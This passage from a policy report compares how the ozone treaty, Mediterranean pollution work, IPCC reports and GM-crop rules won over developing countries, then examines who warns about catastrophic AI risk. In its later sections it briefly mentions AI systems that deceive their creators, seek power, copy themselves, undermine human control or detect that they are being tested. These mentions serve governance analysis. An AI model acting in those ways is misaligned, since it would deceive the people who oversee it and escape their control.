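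Haas and Litfin disagree less than it first appears. Litfin also traces the treaties to a small group of experts without conventional political or economic resources, and Haas's community includes the kind of officials she would call brokers. They differ over why these people succeeded. If Haas is right, agreement among scientists is the main thing to look for. If Litfin is right, a skilled intermediary can persuade a government while the science is still in dispute, and an unskilled one can fail even when it is settled. Britain doesn't fit either theory neatly. The man who reported the ozone hole worked there, but its government still resisted strict limits in 1987.

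### Who joined, and when

Mexico was the first country to ratify the Protocol, on 31 March 1988, three weeks before the United States. Egypt, Nigeria and Kenya followed in the same year. Molina was born in Mexico, Tolba was Egyptian and Kenya hosts UNEP, so personal links may have helped, though the dates alone cannot show this. The table gives the dates on which six large developing countries joined the three ozone agreements. One of these, the London Amendment of June 1990, set up a fund for developing countries.

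| Country | Vienna Convention | Montreal Protocol | London Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | September 1987 | 31 March 1988 | October 1991 |
| Nigeria | October 1988 | 31 October 1988 | September 2001 |
| Kenya | November 1988 | 9 November 1988 | September 1994 |
| Brazil | March 1990 | 19 March 1990 | October 1992 |
| China | September 1989 | 14 June 1991 | 14 June 1991 |
| India | March 1991 | 19 June 1992 | 19 June 1992 |

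China and India each accepted the London Amendment on the day they accepted the Protocol, so neither ever belonged to the treaty in its 1987 form. (Indian ministers have also given 17 September 1992 as the date India became a member, but that is when the treaty took effect for India, ninety days after it joined.) Both countries had already joined the Vienna Convention, which describes the problem but requires no cuts. China joined it 21 months before accepting the Protocol.

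More than 20 developing countries had joined before the London meeting, when no fund existed. They may have expected money later, but the terms of the original treaty explain more of their decision.

### The terms of 1987

The first term offered to developing countries was more time to comply. Under the original Article 5, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person could delay every cut by ten years, provided it stayed under that limit. It would then have to make cuts from either the limit or its average use in 1995 to 1997, whichever was lower. Members also promised to help developing countries find substitutes and to arrange aid and credit for them, but the treaty did not specify how much.

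The ozone treaty gave developing countries extra time to cut ozone-depleting chemicals if they used little per person, so joining was an easy commitment for a country with few refrigerators. Some developing countries got worse terms. At the London meeting, one that had stayed out complained that it used too much per person to qualify for the delay and would have had to follow the rich countries' timetable.

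The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out by restricting their trade with members. Under the original Article 4, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members by 1 January 1990, a year after the treaty took effect. They then had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban those too. They also had to consider banning goods made with CFCs, which could have covered electronics. Members agreed to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members and to stop subsidising them. A state that obeyed the limits and reported its data could avoid the import bans without joining.

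In London, members went further and agreed to stop exporting CFCs to non-members from 1993. This mattered to countries that made no CFCs, because they needed them to service the refrigerators and cold stores they already had. Sri Lanka, South Africa, Zambia, Brazil and Chile all joined between December 1989 and March 1990, around the start of the first import ban. The timing is consistent with trade pressure, but also with governments wanting a seat at the London meeting before members decided on funding.

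China and India were in a stronger position. Both made their own CFCs and had large home markets, so a trade ban threatened some of their exports but not their CFC supply. They could therefore wait for a better offer.

### The price of China and India

When the parties met in London in June 1990, Tolba told them that the treaty's 60 members accounted for over 90% of the world's production and consumption of the chemicals. He said that two countries still outside the treaty held more than a third of the world's people and needed incentives to skip the CFC stage of industrial growth. He was describing China and India, where few households had a refrigerator. If households there bought CFC refrigerators in large numbers, they could cancel much of the rich countries' cuts.

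UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records developing countries' objections. One delegate had turned investors away because of the CFC quota. Another complained that rich countries had passed laws to stop exports of harmful technology but said they could not guarantee transfers of harmless technology. Others raised debt, the price of substitutes and the importance of refrigeration for food. Delegates generally agreed that the ozone layer was in danger but disagreed over who should pay to protect it.

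WMO's figures gave tropical countries another reason to bargain. Ozone was falling by nearly 0.5% a year over central Europe and Canada, while satellites measured a fall of 2–3% over 11 years around the equator, about half that rate. Tropical countries had the least to gain from the treaty, but they were being asked to give up an industry they had barely started.

During the 1990 talks, Chinese and Indian delegates drafted terms that included payment for the extra cost of switching, a grace period of about ten years and access to the new technology. They got most of what they wanted. Under UNEP's *Decision II/8*, a Multilateral Fund would pay "all agreed incremental costs" of developing members, on top of existing aid. An incremental cost is what a factory spends to do without the controlled chemical, beyond what it would have spent anyway, such as the cost of new machinery for a refrigerator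 plant. Seven developing and seven industrial countries sat on the committee that ran the Fund. If they could not agree, a decision needed a majority in each group as well as two-thirds overall, so either group could block it.

The Fund's size depended on who joined the treaty. UNEP's *Annex IV* gave it $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more "when more countries become Parties". The text names no country, but donors set similar conditions. Margaret Thatcher, then Britain's prime minister, offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

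At the end of the London meeting, India's delegate called the original treaty discriminatory but said the new text met many of her country's concerns. She and China's delegate both promised to recommend it to their governments. A year later in Nairobi, the parties welcomed the news that China was joining and raised the Fund to $200 million, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1991). Up to $40 million of the promised increase remained when India joined in June 1992.

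Developing members also won a safeguard that is unusually explicit for a treaty. Under the amended Article 5, their capacity to meet the limits "will depend upon" rich countries delivering money and technology. If a government cannot comply because the help was inadequate, it may notify the other members, who may not start proceedings against it while they consider the case.

### India's limit and India's use

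The numbers for India show how little the per-person limit constrained it.

1. India had about 846 million people at its 1991 census. At 0.3 kilograms each, it could use about 254,000 tonnes a year.
2. Its draft national programme, prepared with the help of the Tata Energy Research Institute in Delhi, put actual use in 1991 at 10,370 tonnes, according to India Environment Portal's *The will is there, but not the funds*.
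3. That is about 12 grams per person, or 4% of the limit.

The comparison is rough because the treaty weights each chemical by the damage it does. But even if all 10,370 tonnes had been halon-1301, a fire-fighting gas that counts at ten times its weight and is the strongest chemical on the original list, the total would have been about 41% of India's limit. Without the weighting, Indian use could have grown by 15% a year for more than 20 years before reaching the limit.

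The limit was therefore not why India stayed out in 1987, since the costs would come later. After the ten years, India would have to cut from its average use in 1995 to 1997, which was bound to be far below 0.3 kilograms a head, while rich countries cut from their much higher 1986 levels. The London meeting then replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, or 2010 for developing countries. India would have to close a CFC industry it was still building up. By the late 1990s it was the world's seventh-largest consumer of CFCs, according to India Environment Portal's *Measure for measure*.

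Indrani Chandrashekharan of India's environment ministry described the country's accession as "still contingent" on the Fund's help with incremental costs, on technology, and on the availability of substitutes at home. T. R. Baalu, the environment minister, later told the Parliament of India that the Fund had approved $132.6 million for 352 Indian projects, which would remove 12,800 weighted tonnes at about $10 per kilogram.

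### An ozone office in the ministry

The Fund also paid for government staff. Mongabay-India's *The journey of phasing out ozone depleting substances* (2025) recounts that in 1993 India drew up its national programme and its environment ministry set up an "ozone cell" to keep the phase-out on schedule. Most developing members opened a similar office with the Fund's support. The staff collect data on imports, prepare projects for funding, draft rules and report to UNEP. Many ministries previously had nobody doing any of this work.

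Haas expects experts to gain government posts first and governments to change policy afterwards. Here the state joined first, in return for money that also paid for an ozone office. Officials there could still come to believe in the treaty, because over years of work on ozone they learn the causal argument, meet their counterparts abroad and develop a professional stake in the treaty's success.

India's record partly fits that hope. Binding national rules on production, use and trade came into force on 19 July 2000, according to a ministerial statement to the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2003). That was about seven years after the ministry created the ozone cell, which suggests that the office had work to do before the law could function. India then ended its production and use of CFCs in August 2008, 17 months before it had to. A government doing only the minimum would have used that time,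 although the Fund was paying for the closure and may have made an early finish attractive.

Less encouragingly, India's ozone office has depended on outside support for decades. UNDP's *Phase-out of Ozone-depleting substances* describes the sixth phase of a project to strengthen India's institutions for the treaty. Continuing a policy after the funding ends is a sign of conviction, but donors have never stopped paying for long enough to test this.

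Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many products. They do not deplete ozone, but they warm the climate. When other members wanted to limit HFCs under the Protocol, India opposed even discussing it. *Montreal Protocol*, an article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, reported a delegate's explanation that India would not change its position until its separate talks with the United States had progressed. At the 2013 meeting, South Africa broke with India, China and Brazil and called for formal talks, according to the magazine's *South Africa, Philippines break ranks with developing nations on HFCs*.

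Members agreed to limit HFCs in the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which India ratified on 27 September 2021, according to Chronicle India's *Ratification of Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol*. India is in a group of countries that must freeze their HFC use in 2028, four years later than most developing countries, and cut it by 85% by 2047. An official could accept all the ozone science and still think that HFCs, as a climate problem, belonged in a climate treaty. Yet after two decades of ozone offices, India was again bargaining over time and terms, much as it had in 1990. The offices seem to have made officials competent and reliable at carrying out duties their government had accepted, but there is little sign that they made the government want new ones.

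### What AI lacks

Governments trying to spread a norm on catastrophic AI risk lack all three things that made the ozone bargain possible. The first was a harm that anyone could measure. WMO had run a global network of ozone stations since the 1950s, and by 1990 its secretary-general could tell delegates how much ozone had been lost, by region and year. Tests of AI models measure what a model can do or how it behaves in a staged situation. They don't produce a yearly figure for damage, and an official in Brasília cannot check the results against a local station's readings.

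The availability of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals also made it easier to join. Robert Falkner observes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) that ozone depletion was better suited to a mainly technological solution than many other environmental problems, which gave companies a central role. A refrigerator with a different gas still keeps food cold, so governments could promise voters the same product, and DuPont could expect to sell the replacement gas. Nobody yet sells a frontier model that is as useful as the others but can't be catastrophically misused, since much of the danger comes from the same abilities that customers pay for.

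The third is the Multilateral Fund, which paid an agreed cost of obeying a rule. Ministries have heard many calls for money to build AI capacity, which is a broader purpose. Engineers could price a new production line, but it is harder to say what a country without AI developers spends to comply with a norm on frontier AI, beyond the salaries of some testers and the computers they use. Donors were also wary from the start of repeating the arrangement. One large contributor told the London meeting that the programme should set no precedent, and the parties wrote into their decision that it was "without prejudice" to arrangements on other environmental issues.

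China and India had bargaining power over the ozone treaty that few middle-income governments have over AI. The chemicals in their future refrigerators could have undone the treaty, so rich countries had a selfish reason to pay them to join. If Nigeria or Indonesia refused every norm on frontier AI, the same companies would still build the most capable models, so donors have less reason to pay these countries to agree.

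## When have other scientific warnings moved middle-income governments?

Developing countries joined the ozone treaty largely for funding, extra time to comply and access to trade. Persuasion played a larger part in the responses to pollution in the Mediterranean, climate change in India and genetically modified crops in Africa. Some of these countries were not middle-income at the time. The World Bank classed India as low-income until the late 2000s, and most of the African countries in the crop dispute were also low-income.

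### Marine scientists in Algeria and Egypt

In 1975 the countries around the Mediterranean adopted an action plan against pollution, organised by UNEP. Agreement was not easy to reach because the group included such rivals as Greece and Turkey, and Israel and several Arab states. Their first treaties, in 1976, covered oil spills and waste dumping by ships. But most of the pollution came from land, as sewage, factory waste and farm chemicals, and cleaning it up meant regulating industry at home.

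Algeria, which had the most obvious reason to refuse, stayed out of the 1976 convention. It was building heavy industry along its coast, and its officials suspected that rich countries wanted poor ones to pay for a problem that northern factories had caused. President Houari Boumediene reportedly said he was against improving the environment if it meant less bread for Algerians.

UNEP needed measurements from the whole sea, so it trained scientists and supplied instruments to more than 80 laboratories in 16 countries. Marine scientists who had received little money or attention from their governments now had equipment, foreign colleagues and data about their own coasts. They were the obvious people to consult when governments set up environment agencies.

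Peter Haas built his theory of expert influence partly on the Mediterranean Action Plan. In *Do regimes matter?* (1989), he concluded that governments complied with the plan because it had given power to a group of experts, who then steered their governments towards new goals. He compared how well placed scientists were in each coastal state's administration with how far its government went in supporting the plan and controlling pollution at home. Governments acted more strongly where marine scientists had gained posts.

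Algeria and Egypt are his key examples because both changed course. Algeria joined the convention in 1981 and passed a general environmental law in 1983. Egypt set up an environment agency in 1982. In 1983 both accepted a protocol on pollution from land, the part of the plan that cost industry most.

Haas considered whether a powerful state had imposed the rules. The most likely candidate was France, which had the region's strongest marine science, but the rules grew broader than France had first wanted. Tourism could also explain the rules, since dirty beaches drive visitors away, but Algeria depended on oil and gas and had few foreign tourists.

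Reverse causation is harder to rule out. A government that has already decided to take pollution seriously will hire marine scientists, so their posts would be a result of the change. Many states were creating environment agencies in those years, often in imitation of richer states. The order of events in Algeria supports Haas's account, because the scientists' work with UNEP began while the government was still hostile. But a comparison of fewer than twenty states can't settle the matter.

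Haas also measured what governments did, not whether the sea became cleaner. Egypt had its agency in 1982 but no comprehensive environmental law until 1994. That 12-year gap is longer than the seven years between India's ozone office and its binding ozone rules.

Haas and his father, the political scientist Ernst Haas, later studied thirteen international organisations in the same way. In *Learning to Learn* (Haas and Haas, 1995), they judged that only UNEP and the World Bank had fully built environmental concerns into their work. The World Bank first put its environmental specialists in a separate department, where they had no leverage over the people approving loans. It later placed them in each lending division, where they drafted the rules for assessing projects, and by 1994 it had added nearly two hundred of them. A government could make the same mistake with an AI unit if it kept the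 unit apart from the officials who buy software or license companies.

Haas and Haas describe three ways such organisations teach governments: they publish standards for officials to adopt, train officials, and run joint projects in which people learn by doing. They concede that adopting published standards is often imitation. Many developing countries, for instance, based their chemical safety laws on exposure limits from the World Health Organization. The Mediterranean plan relied more on training and joint work, which took years but left each country with people who understood the reasons for the rules.

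### Climate reports in India

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments, published its first report in 1990. By the end of the decade, researchers had studied how such reports affected policy in rich countries. The political scientist Frank Biermann examined whether they had the same effect in India, which he chose as a pivotal developing country. He concluded in *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?* (1999) that the reports had a limited effect there, mainly because global environmental problems ranked low on the national agenda, India had little independent capacity to study them, and few Southern experts helped write the reports.

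An earlier study by two engineers, Kandlikar and Sagar (1997), in *Climate Change Science and Policy*, gives more detail on each. Both studies were part of the Global Environmental Assessment project based at Harvard, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams would be.

Climate change reached Indian politics when politicians and the English-language press were preoccupied with growth and trade. In 1991 a new government, the fourth in two years, accepted an economic restructuring programme in return for emergency loans. Kandlikar and Sagar found a report of only one discussion of climate change in parliament. But Indians were willing to argue about a global treaty when they could see what they might lose. In the same years, proposed trade rules on patents led to a vigorous debate among Delhi's elite and poor farmers alike, mainly because people feared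 that foreign companies would take over traditional knowledge.

Kandlikar and Sagar distinguish two kinds of research capacity. Reactive capacity lets a country work out what a foreign finding or proposal means for it, while proactive capacity lets it shape the international discussion. India had a little reactive capacity. It spent a tiny fraction of what many rich countries spent on climate research and concentrated on a few subjects of national importance, such as the monsoon and its own emissions. Indian scientists belonged to international networks, but these always ran through colleagues in the North.

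Even a small national capacity to measure emissions could make a large difference. Flooded rice fields give off methane, a greenhouse gas. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that India's fields emitted 37.8 million tonnes a year, while Indian scientists estimated 3 to 4 million. The higher figure came from applying measurements made on experimental plots in Europe and America to Indian farms. Without its own measurements, the Indian government would have had to negotiate using an estimate about ten times too high.

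### Who owns the oceans and forests?

The best-known dispute over the figures was about method. In its 1990–91 yearbook, the World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington, concluded that developing countries contributed nearly half of global warming. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi replied in 1991 with *Global Warming in an Unequal World*. Down To Earth's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming* summarises the dispute, though the magazine is closely tied to their centre.

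Oceans, soils and forests absorb part of what people emit, so a country's estimated contribution to warming depends on how much of that absorption it is credited with. The World Resources Institute (WRI) divided the absorption among countries in proportion to their emissions. Agarwal and Narain objected that this gave the largest share to the biggest polluters, and divided it by population instead.

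Suppose a rich country has 20% of the world's people and emits 80 units of carbon dioxide, and a poor one has 80% of the people and emits 20. Nature absorbs 50 of the 100 units.

- **Sharing by emissions:** the rich country can claim 40 units of absorption and the poor one 10. Their net emissions are 40 and 10, so the poor country is responsible for a fifth of the problem.
- **Sharing by population:** the rich country can claim 10 units and the poor one 40, which is more than it emits. Net emissions are 70 for the rich country and none for the poor one.

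Neither calculation contains an error. They differ because each makes a different assumption about who owns the earth's natural capacity to remove greenhouse gases from the atmosphere, and climate science can't settle that question. Under Agarwal and Narain's method, India and China did not contribute to global warming. Agarwal and Narain also complained that WRI had estimated deforestation from outdated or single-year figures, and N. S. Jodha, a researcher in Kathmandu, repeated this complaint in a comment archived by India Environment Portal (1992).

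The IPCC didn't use WRI's method, but the dispute gave Indian officials a reason to look for hidden assumptions in any foreign report. In a companion paper, *Science as Power in International Environmental Negotiations* (2000), Biermann looked for such assumptions in assessments of climate, ozone and biodiversity. He found that many parts of these reports did not seem to favour either side. But in a number of cases the authors had disadvantaged or overlooked the South by leaving out information, framing the problem in a way that supported one view, or choosing one method over another. He argued that even a few such cases did damage, because they confirmed a general suspicion that Southern governments could not take "international science" at face value.

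Agarwal and Narain accepted that greenhouse gases were warming the planet, but they rejected the allocation of blame and the idea that India should pay for the remedy. Equal emission rights per person became a lasting theme of India's climate diplomacy. In 2007 Prime Minister Manmohan Singh promised that India's emissions per head would never exceed the average of the developed countries. Local experts had helped bring the science into Indian politics, along with the claim that rich countries should act first.

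### What makes a report count

Researchers on the Harvard project compared many such cases, from acid rain in Eastern Europe to rainfall forecasts for farmers in Zimbabwe, to learn why some scientific assessments changed decisions while others went unread. In *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, Clark, Mitchell and Cash conclude that the process of making a report, including who took part and who argued with whom, mattered more than the text. The researchers had expected the quality of the reports to explain the difference, but changed their minds halfway through the project.

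They concluded that an assessment needs to have three qualities in the eyes of its users:

- **Salience:** users think that the information bears on a decision they have to make.
- **Credibility:** they think that the science is sound.
- **Legitimacy:** they think that the process was fair and took account of people like them.

An assessment needs some minimum of credibility, salience and legitimacy, and even then it may fail. Each audience judges these qualities for itself, so officials in Washington and Delhi can reasonably differ over the same document. Scientists everywhere found the IPCC's reports highly credible, but in India in the 1990s the reports had little salience, for the reasons Kandlikar and Sagar give, and their legitimacy was in doubt.

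Clark and colleagues warn that steps to improve one quality of an assessment often weaken another. Recruiting only the most cited specialists may make it look like a rich countries' club, but adding less well-known scientists whom governments trust may weaken its standing with researchers. Involving officials makes a report more useful to them but can make it look political to others. Haas (2018) similarly writes in *Preserving the epistemic authority of science in world politics* that science's influence over states depends on how much legitimacy scientific institutions have with the audience concerned.

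The three qualities are easy to misuse as an explanation, because if a government ignores a report, anyone can say afterwards that the report must have lacked legitimacy there. The project chose its cases to develop propositions and left testing them to others. A fair test would establish what officials thought of a report before they decided how to respond to it.

### Genetically modified crops in Africa

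Genetically modified (GM) crops contain inserted genes, such as one that lets cotton or maize produce its own insecticide. Farmers in the United States adopted these crops quickly in the late 1990s, while European governments, facing public opposition, approved very few. The European approach relied on precaution, which lets a regulator refuse a product before anyone has proved it harmful. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in 2000, applied a version of this to trade by letting a country refuse a GM import even if the evidence of harm is uncertain.

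Most African governments chose precaution. When the American political scientist Robert Paarlberg published *Starved for Science* in 2008, South Africa was the only country south of the Sahara with an established record of growing GM crops commercially. Paarlberg argued that Africans had imported the caution from Europe, through several channels:

- European aid agencies paid for advice and training on biosafety.
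- UNEP, with international funding, helped more than 100 countries draft biosafety rules, which he thought steered them towards the European model.
- International campaign groups warned African governments and the public about the dangers.
- African exporters feared losing customers in Europe, which bought far more of their farm produce than the United States did.
- African officials and professionals had close ties to Europe and tended to share its tastes.

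In 2002 Zambia refused American food aid containing GM maize, although nearly three million of its people were short of food. The government sent a group of its own scientists to South Africa, Europe and the United States, and kept the ban after they advised caution.

Paarlberg's critics reply that he understates the role of Africans. In the Cartagena talks, the developing countries wanted stricter rules than the European Union did. One of their leaders was Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, the head of Ethiopia's environmental authority. He and his colleagues did not depend on European donors for their views. African governments later drew up a model law stricter than the protocol.

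Other critics point out that the United States was exporting its norms too. American aid programmes trained African regulators, with the aim of getting the crops approved. Noah Zerbe argued in *Feeding the famine?* (2004) that American food aid in southern Africa served to open markets for GM crops. Zambia's neighbours Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe accepted the maize only if it was milled first, so that farmers couldn't plant it. They were evidently more concerned about seed and exports than about whether the maize was safe to eat.

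Differences between countries also suggest that European influence alone does not explain policy on GM crops. South Africa sold fruit and wine to Europe and joined the Cartagena Protocol, yet its farmers grew GM maize and cotton. It had its own plant scientists and large commercial farms that wanted the seed. Burkina Faso depended heavily on European aid but still approved GM cotton in 2008. It gave the crop up several years later because the fibres were too short to fetch a good price.

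Paarlberg's argument about the effect of rules that nobody can apply is stronger. If a ministry requires a full risk assessment before approving a crop but employs no one who can do one, it has in practice banned the crop, even if officials never decide that GM maize is dangerous. A company needs a permit to bring in seed, but people can use a foreign AI model over the internet unless the government acts to stop them. A strict AI law without staff to enforce it would therefore probably change nothing.

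This warning was the most successful of the three and had the weakest scientific support. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found that GM foods on the market were as safe to eat as other foods. But laboratory tests could not settle concerns about seed companies' power, wild relatives of crops and export markets. Aarti Gupta, who studied the Cartagena talks for the Harvard project, found that governments could agree on sharing biosafety information only after they had dealt with the dispute over whether there was a problem and, if so, what kind.

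Kenya's cabinet banned imports of GM food in November 2012, two months after French researchers reported tumours in rats fed GM maize. The journal retracted the paper a year later, but the ban stayed in place until October 2022, even though Kenya had a biosafety authority throughout. A government that adopts a safety norm after one alarming result may therefore find it hard to revise that norm when the evidence changes.

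### Three more questions for the checklist

Haas's checklist covers whether officials are uncertain, whether experts agree, whether those experts hold office, and whether power relations leave room to act. These cases add three questions, which help explain why some officials never consult an expert.

5. **Is it already a problem at home?** Look for the subject in parliamentary debates, budgets and local news before any foreign report arrives. Mediterranean scientists could point to their own country's coast. India's patent debate and its near silence on climate happened in the same years, so the difference had little to do with how well informed Indians were. A warning can also gain priority by attaching itself to something a government already wants. India's first national climate plan, in 2008, presented solar power and energy saving as development policies that would also help the climate.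 A ministry worried about attacks on its banks might, in the same way, pay for AI testers who could also look for more serious dangers.

6. **Can anyone in the country check the claim?** This takes laboratories, data and people with time to read the foreign work critically. In 2007 the IPCC wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. A paper for India's environment ministry disputed the alarm in 2009, and the IPCC's chairman dismissed it as "voodoo science" before the panel admitted its error in January 2010. Local capacity also strengthens a government that wants to resist. At one IPCC session, according to the newsletter CarbonCopy, Indian delegates objected to a strong link between climate change and violent conflict. They cited studies showing that well-governed places could largely manage the pressure, and the final text made the link much weaker. Officials who can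 do this are harder to persuade, though they will be able to defend what they do accept.

7. **Did anyone in the country help to write it?** The author list gives a first answer. Carnegie Endowment (2023) counted the authors of several recent IPCC reports and found that 42% came from Europe and 19% from North America and the Caribbean. Africa, Asia and Latin America together supplied less than a third, with more than three-quarters of the world's population. The IPCC's rules already call for at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more, on each chapter. Authors have some practical influence too: when governments ask for changes to a draft, they are more likely to get them if the authors come from their own country. The same count is possible for scientific reports on AI.

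One prominent figure from a country is not enough to meet the last condition. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC chairman who made the "voodoo science" remark, was Indian and led the panel from 2002 to 2015. Yet in 2009 India's environment ministry set up its own network of scientists to assess climate change, and in November 2010 the network published a report on four Indian regions, including the Himalayas. Complaints about the IPCC continued. A research centre in Bengaluru hosted a talk on how the panel's three latest special reports had begun to reflect the policy agenda of developed countries (ICTS, 2020).

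## Who warns about catastrophic AI risk, and from where?

Most of the experts who warn governments about catastrophic AI risk work in North America, Britain or China. Small groups in Kenya, South Africa and Argentina share their concern. Larger networks in Africa, India and Brazil use the words "AI safety" mainly for other harms, and their contacts with ministries are better documented than those of the small groups.

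### How the field grew

In a 2024 study of the AI safety field's culture, Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors trace the field to the early 2000s and to people who shared the linked ideas of effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Longtermism is the view that people in the distant future matter greatly to what we should do now. Existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Followers of these ideas built the field through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions, then took jobs in AI companies, universities and policy organisations.

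Large donations sped up the community's growth. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried promised large sums through his foundation's Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that year. The community survived the loss, and policymakers in the United States and Europe soon turned to it for advice.

Ahmed and her co-authors call this network an epistemic community, using the term more loosely than Haas to mean any group with clear shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

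### Do the warners form one community?

The field is strongest on shared values, since many members joined because of them. But those values also separate it from AI ethics, whose researchers concentrate on harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Commentators often describe the two camps as opponents. The wider group that now signs joint warnings includes Chinese company founders and a former president of Ireland. To sign, they had to agree only that some risks to humanity are unacceptable, a much weaker commitment than longtermism.

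The 2026 Singapore Consensus is the best evidence of agreement about causes. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it in July, after a conference Singapore's government organised in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and of the AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea. They agreed that research should prioritise cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, among other dangers. They also reported that AI behaviour that undermines human control is already a major practical problem for people who test models.

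The contributors describe the document as a consensus on technical research priorities, not policy. They can agree that loss of control needs more research while disagreeing about how likely it is. A conference on AI safety also attracts people who already take the subject seriously.

Researchers in the wider field of AI disagree more. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. About two-thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Models have improved greatly since then, and opinions may have changed.

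Leading AI researchers disagree about catastrophic risk. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but he rejects their warnings about losing control of AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They want governments to build resilience to failures and oppose basing policy on fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence. A minister in Brasília who seeks expert advice can therefore hear either view from an eminent researcher.

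Experts who disagree about the danger can still support some of the same measures. The Singapore contributors made "societal resilience" a main research area in 2026 because misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. This area covers monitoring, incident response and faster repair of vulnerable software. Narayanan and Kapoor could endorse much of this without sharing the fear of losing control of AI. A government without AI developers in its country can do some of this work itself.

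The field is weakest on Haas's third criterion, agreed standards for weighing evidence. Bengio and colleagues call for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. They also want more "uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it, and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. They list these thresholds as a research priority, which implies that experts have not yet agreed on them. Ahmed and her co-authors treat forecasting as one of the field's main ways of producing knowledge, but an official trained in law or public health may not accept a forecast as evidence.

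Most people in the field want developers to test powerful models and outsiders to check the results, but they differ over how far policy should go. The Singapore contributors included employees of companies racing to build more capable models, as well as a member of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

The core of the field therefore fits Haas's definition fairly well, but AI researchers as a whole do not. Haas's test is whether such a group would withdraw from the debate if evidence contradicted its causal beliefs. That test is hard to apply here because many of the field's predictions concern future systems, so a decade without a catastrophe would not refute them.

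### Why it did not last in Washington or Beijing

Kalish's thesis at William & Mary in Virginia, *Existential Risk* (2025), compares the record of the movement warning about existential risk from AI in the United States and China from 2015 to 2024. He concludes that the movement had many features of an epistemic community but gained no lasting influence in either country. The Biden administration was at first open to safety regulation, but political division, pressure to deregulate and strategic competition then pushed the subject aside. The Chinese state supported AI ethics principles and gave some experts an institutional role, but its policy put ideological conformity and national security first.

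Kalish blames great-power competition. Both of his cases are great powers, so he cannot show that experts do better where such competition is absent, and his evidence ends before the advances of the past two years. But his explanation is encouraging for middle-income states. Kenya and Argentina are not racing to build the best model, so their governments have less reason to fear losing a lead by listening to safety experts. Their more basic problem is that few such experts live in these countries or speak to their officials.

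### The dialogues modelled on Pugwash

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the closest modern equivalent of the early Pugwash meetings. Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first one near Oxford in October 2023. Others followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI companies, supports the dialogues.

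The participants meet for a few days and sign a joint statement. In Beijing and Shanghai they then presented it to senior Chinese officials and company executives. Their proposals became more specific over time:

- **Oxford, 2023:** coordinated global action on safety research and governance.
- **Beijing, March 2024:** a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves without human control, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction.
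- **Venice, September 2024:** international agreements for AI emergencies, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and research on how to verify them.
- **Shanghai, July 2025:** compulsory safety tests, monitoring before and after release, and red lines that an international body would help to verify.

The Beijing signatories compared their task to the scientific and governmental cooperation that helped avert nuclear war. Their membership also resembles that of the first Pugwash meeting, where China was the only developing country. The dialogues' website names 47 signatories, who are grouped below by their employer's location.

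| Employer's location | Signatories |
|---|---|
| China | 17 |
| United States | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 5 |
| Canada | 4 |
| Singapore | 2 |
| Germany, Ireland and Switzerland | 3 (one each) |
| OECD, the rich countries' policy organisation | 1 |
| Safe AI Forum, the organiser | 4 |
| Middle-income states other than China | 0 |

The site gives no employer for Fu Ying, Dan Baer or Benjamin Prud'homme, so the table places them in China, the United States and Canada based on their known careers. The list is also incomplete for Shanghai. It marks only Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, as a signatory there and omits Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who attended. A few newcomers from other countries could therefore be missing, but the list includes no one from India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria or South Africa.

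The absence follows from the purpose of such meetings. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) is a guide for organisers that draws on Pugwash and other unofficial diplomacy. Fynn Heide, who co-wrote it, also co-founded the Safe AI Forum. The guide concentrates on American and Chinese institutions because these lead in building powerful AI and find it hardest to cooperate. It does recommend inviting people from other countries, partly because a more mixed group might make the meeting feel less like a contest between two rivals, but participants from Canada or Singapore would serve that purpose as well as participants from Kenya.

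That is a sensible way to prevent an accident at a frontier lab, but it does little for a government elsewhere, which gets a finished statement and has no local scientist who heard the arguments and can explain why the signatories chose those red lines. The same people also appear in other forums. Seven of the 14 people on the Singapore Consensus steering committee are IDAIS signatories, and none of the 14 lists an employer in a middle-income state other than China. The few exceptions among the other contributors include an official of India's Ministry of Electronics and IT and Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab.

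### Pugwash on AI, and other attempts

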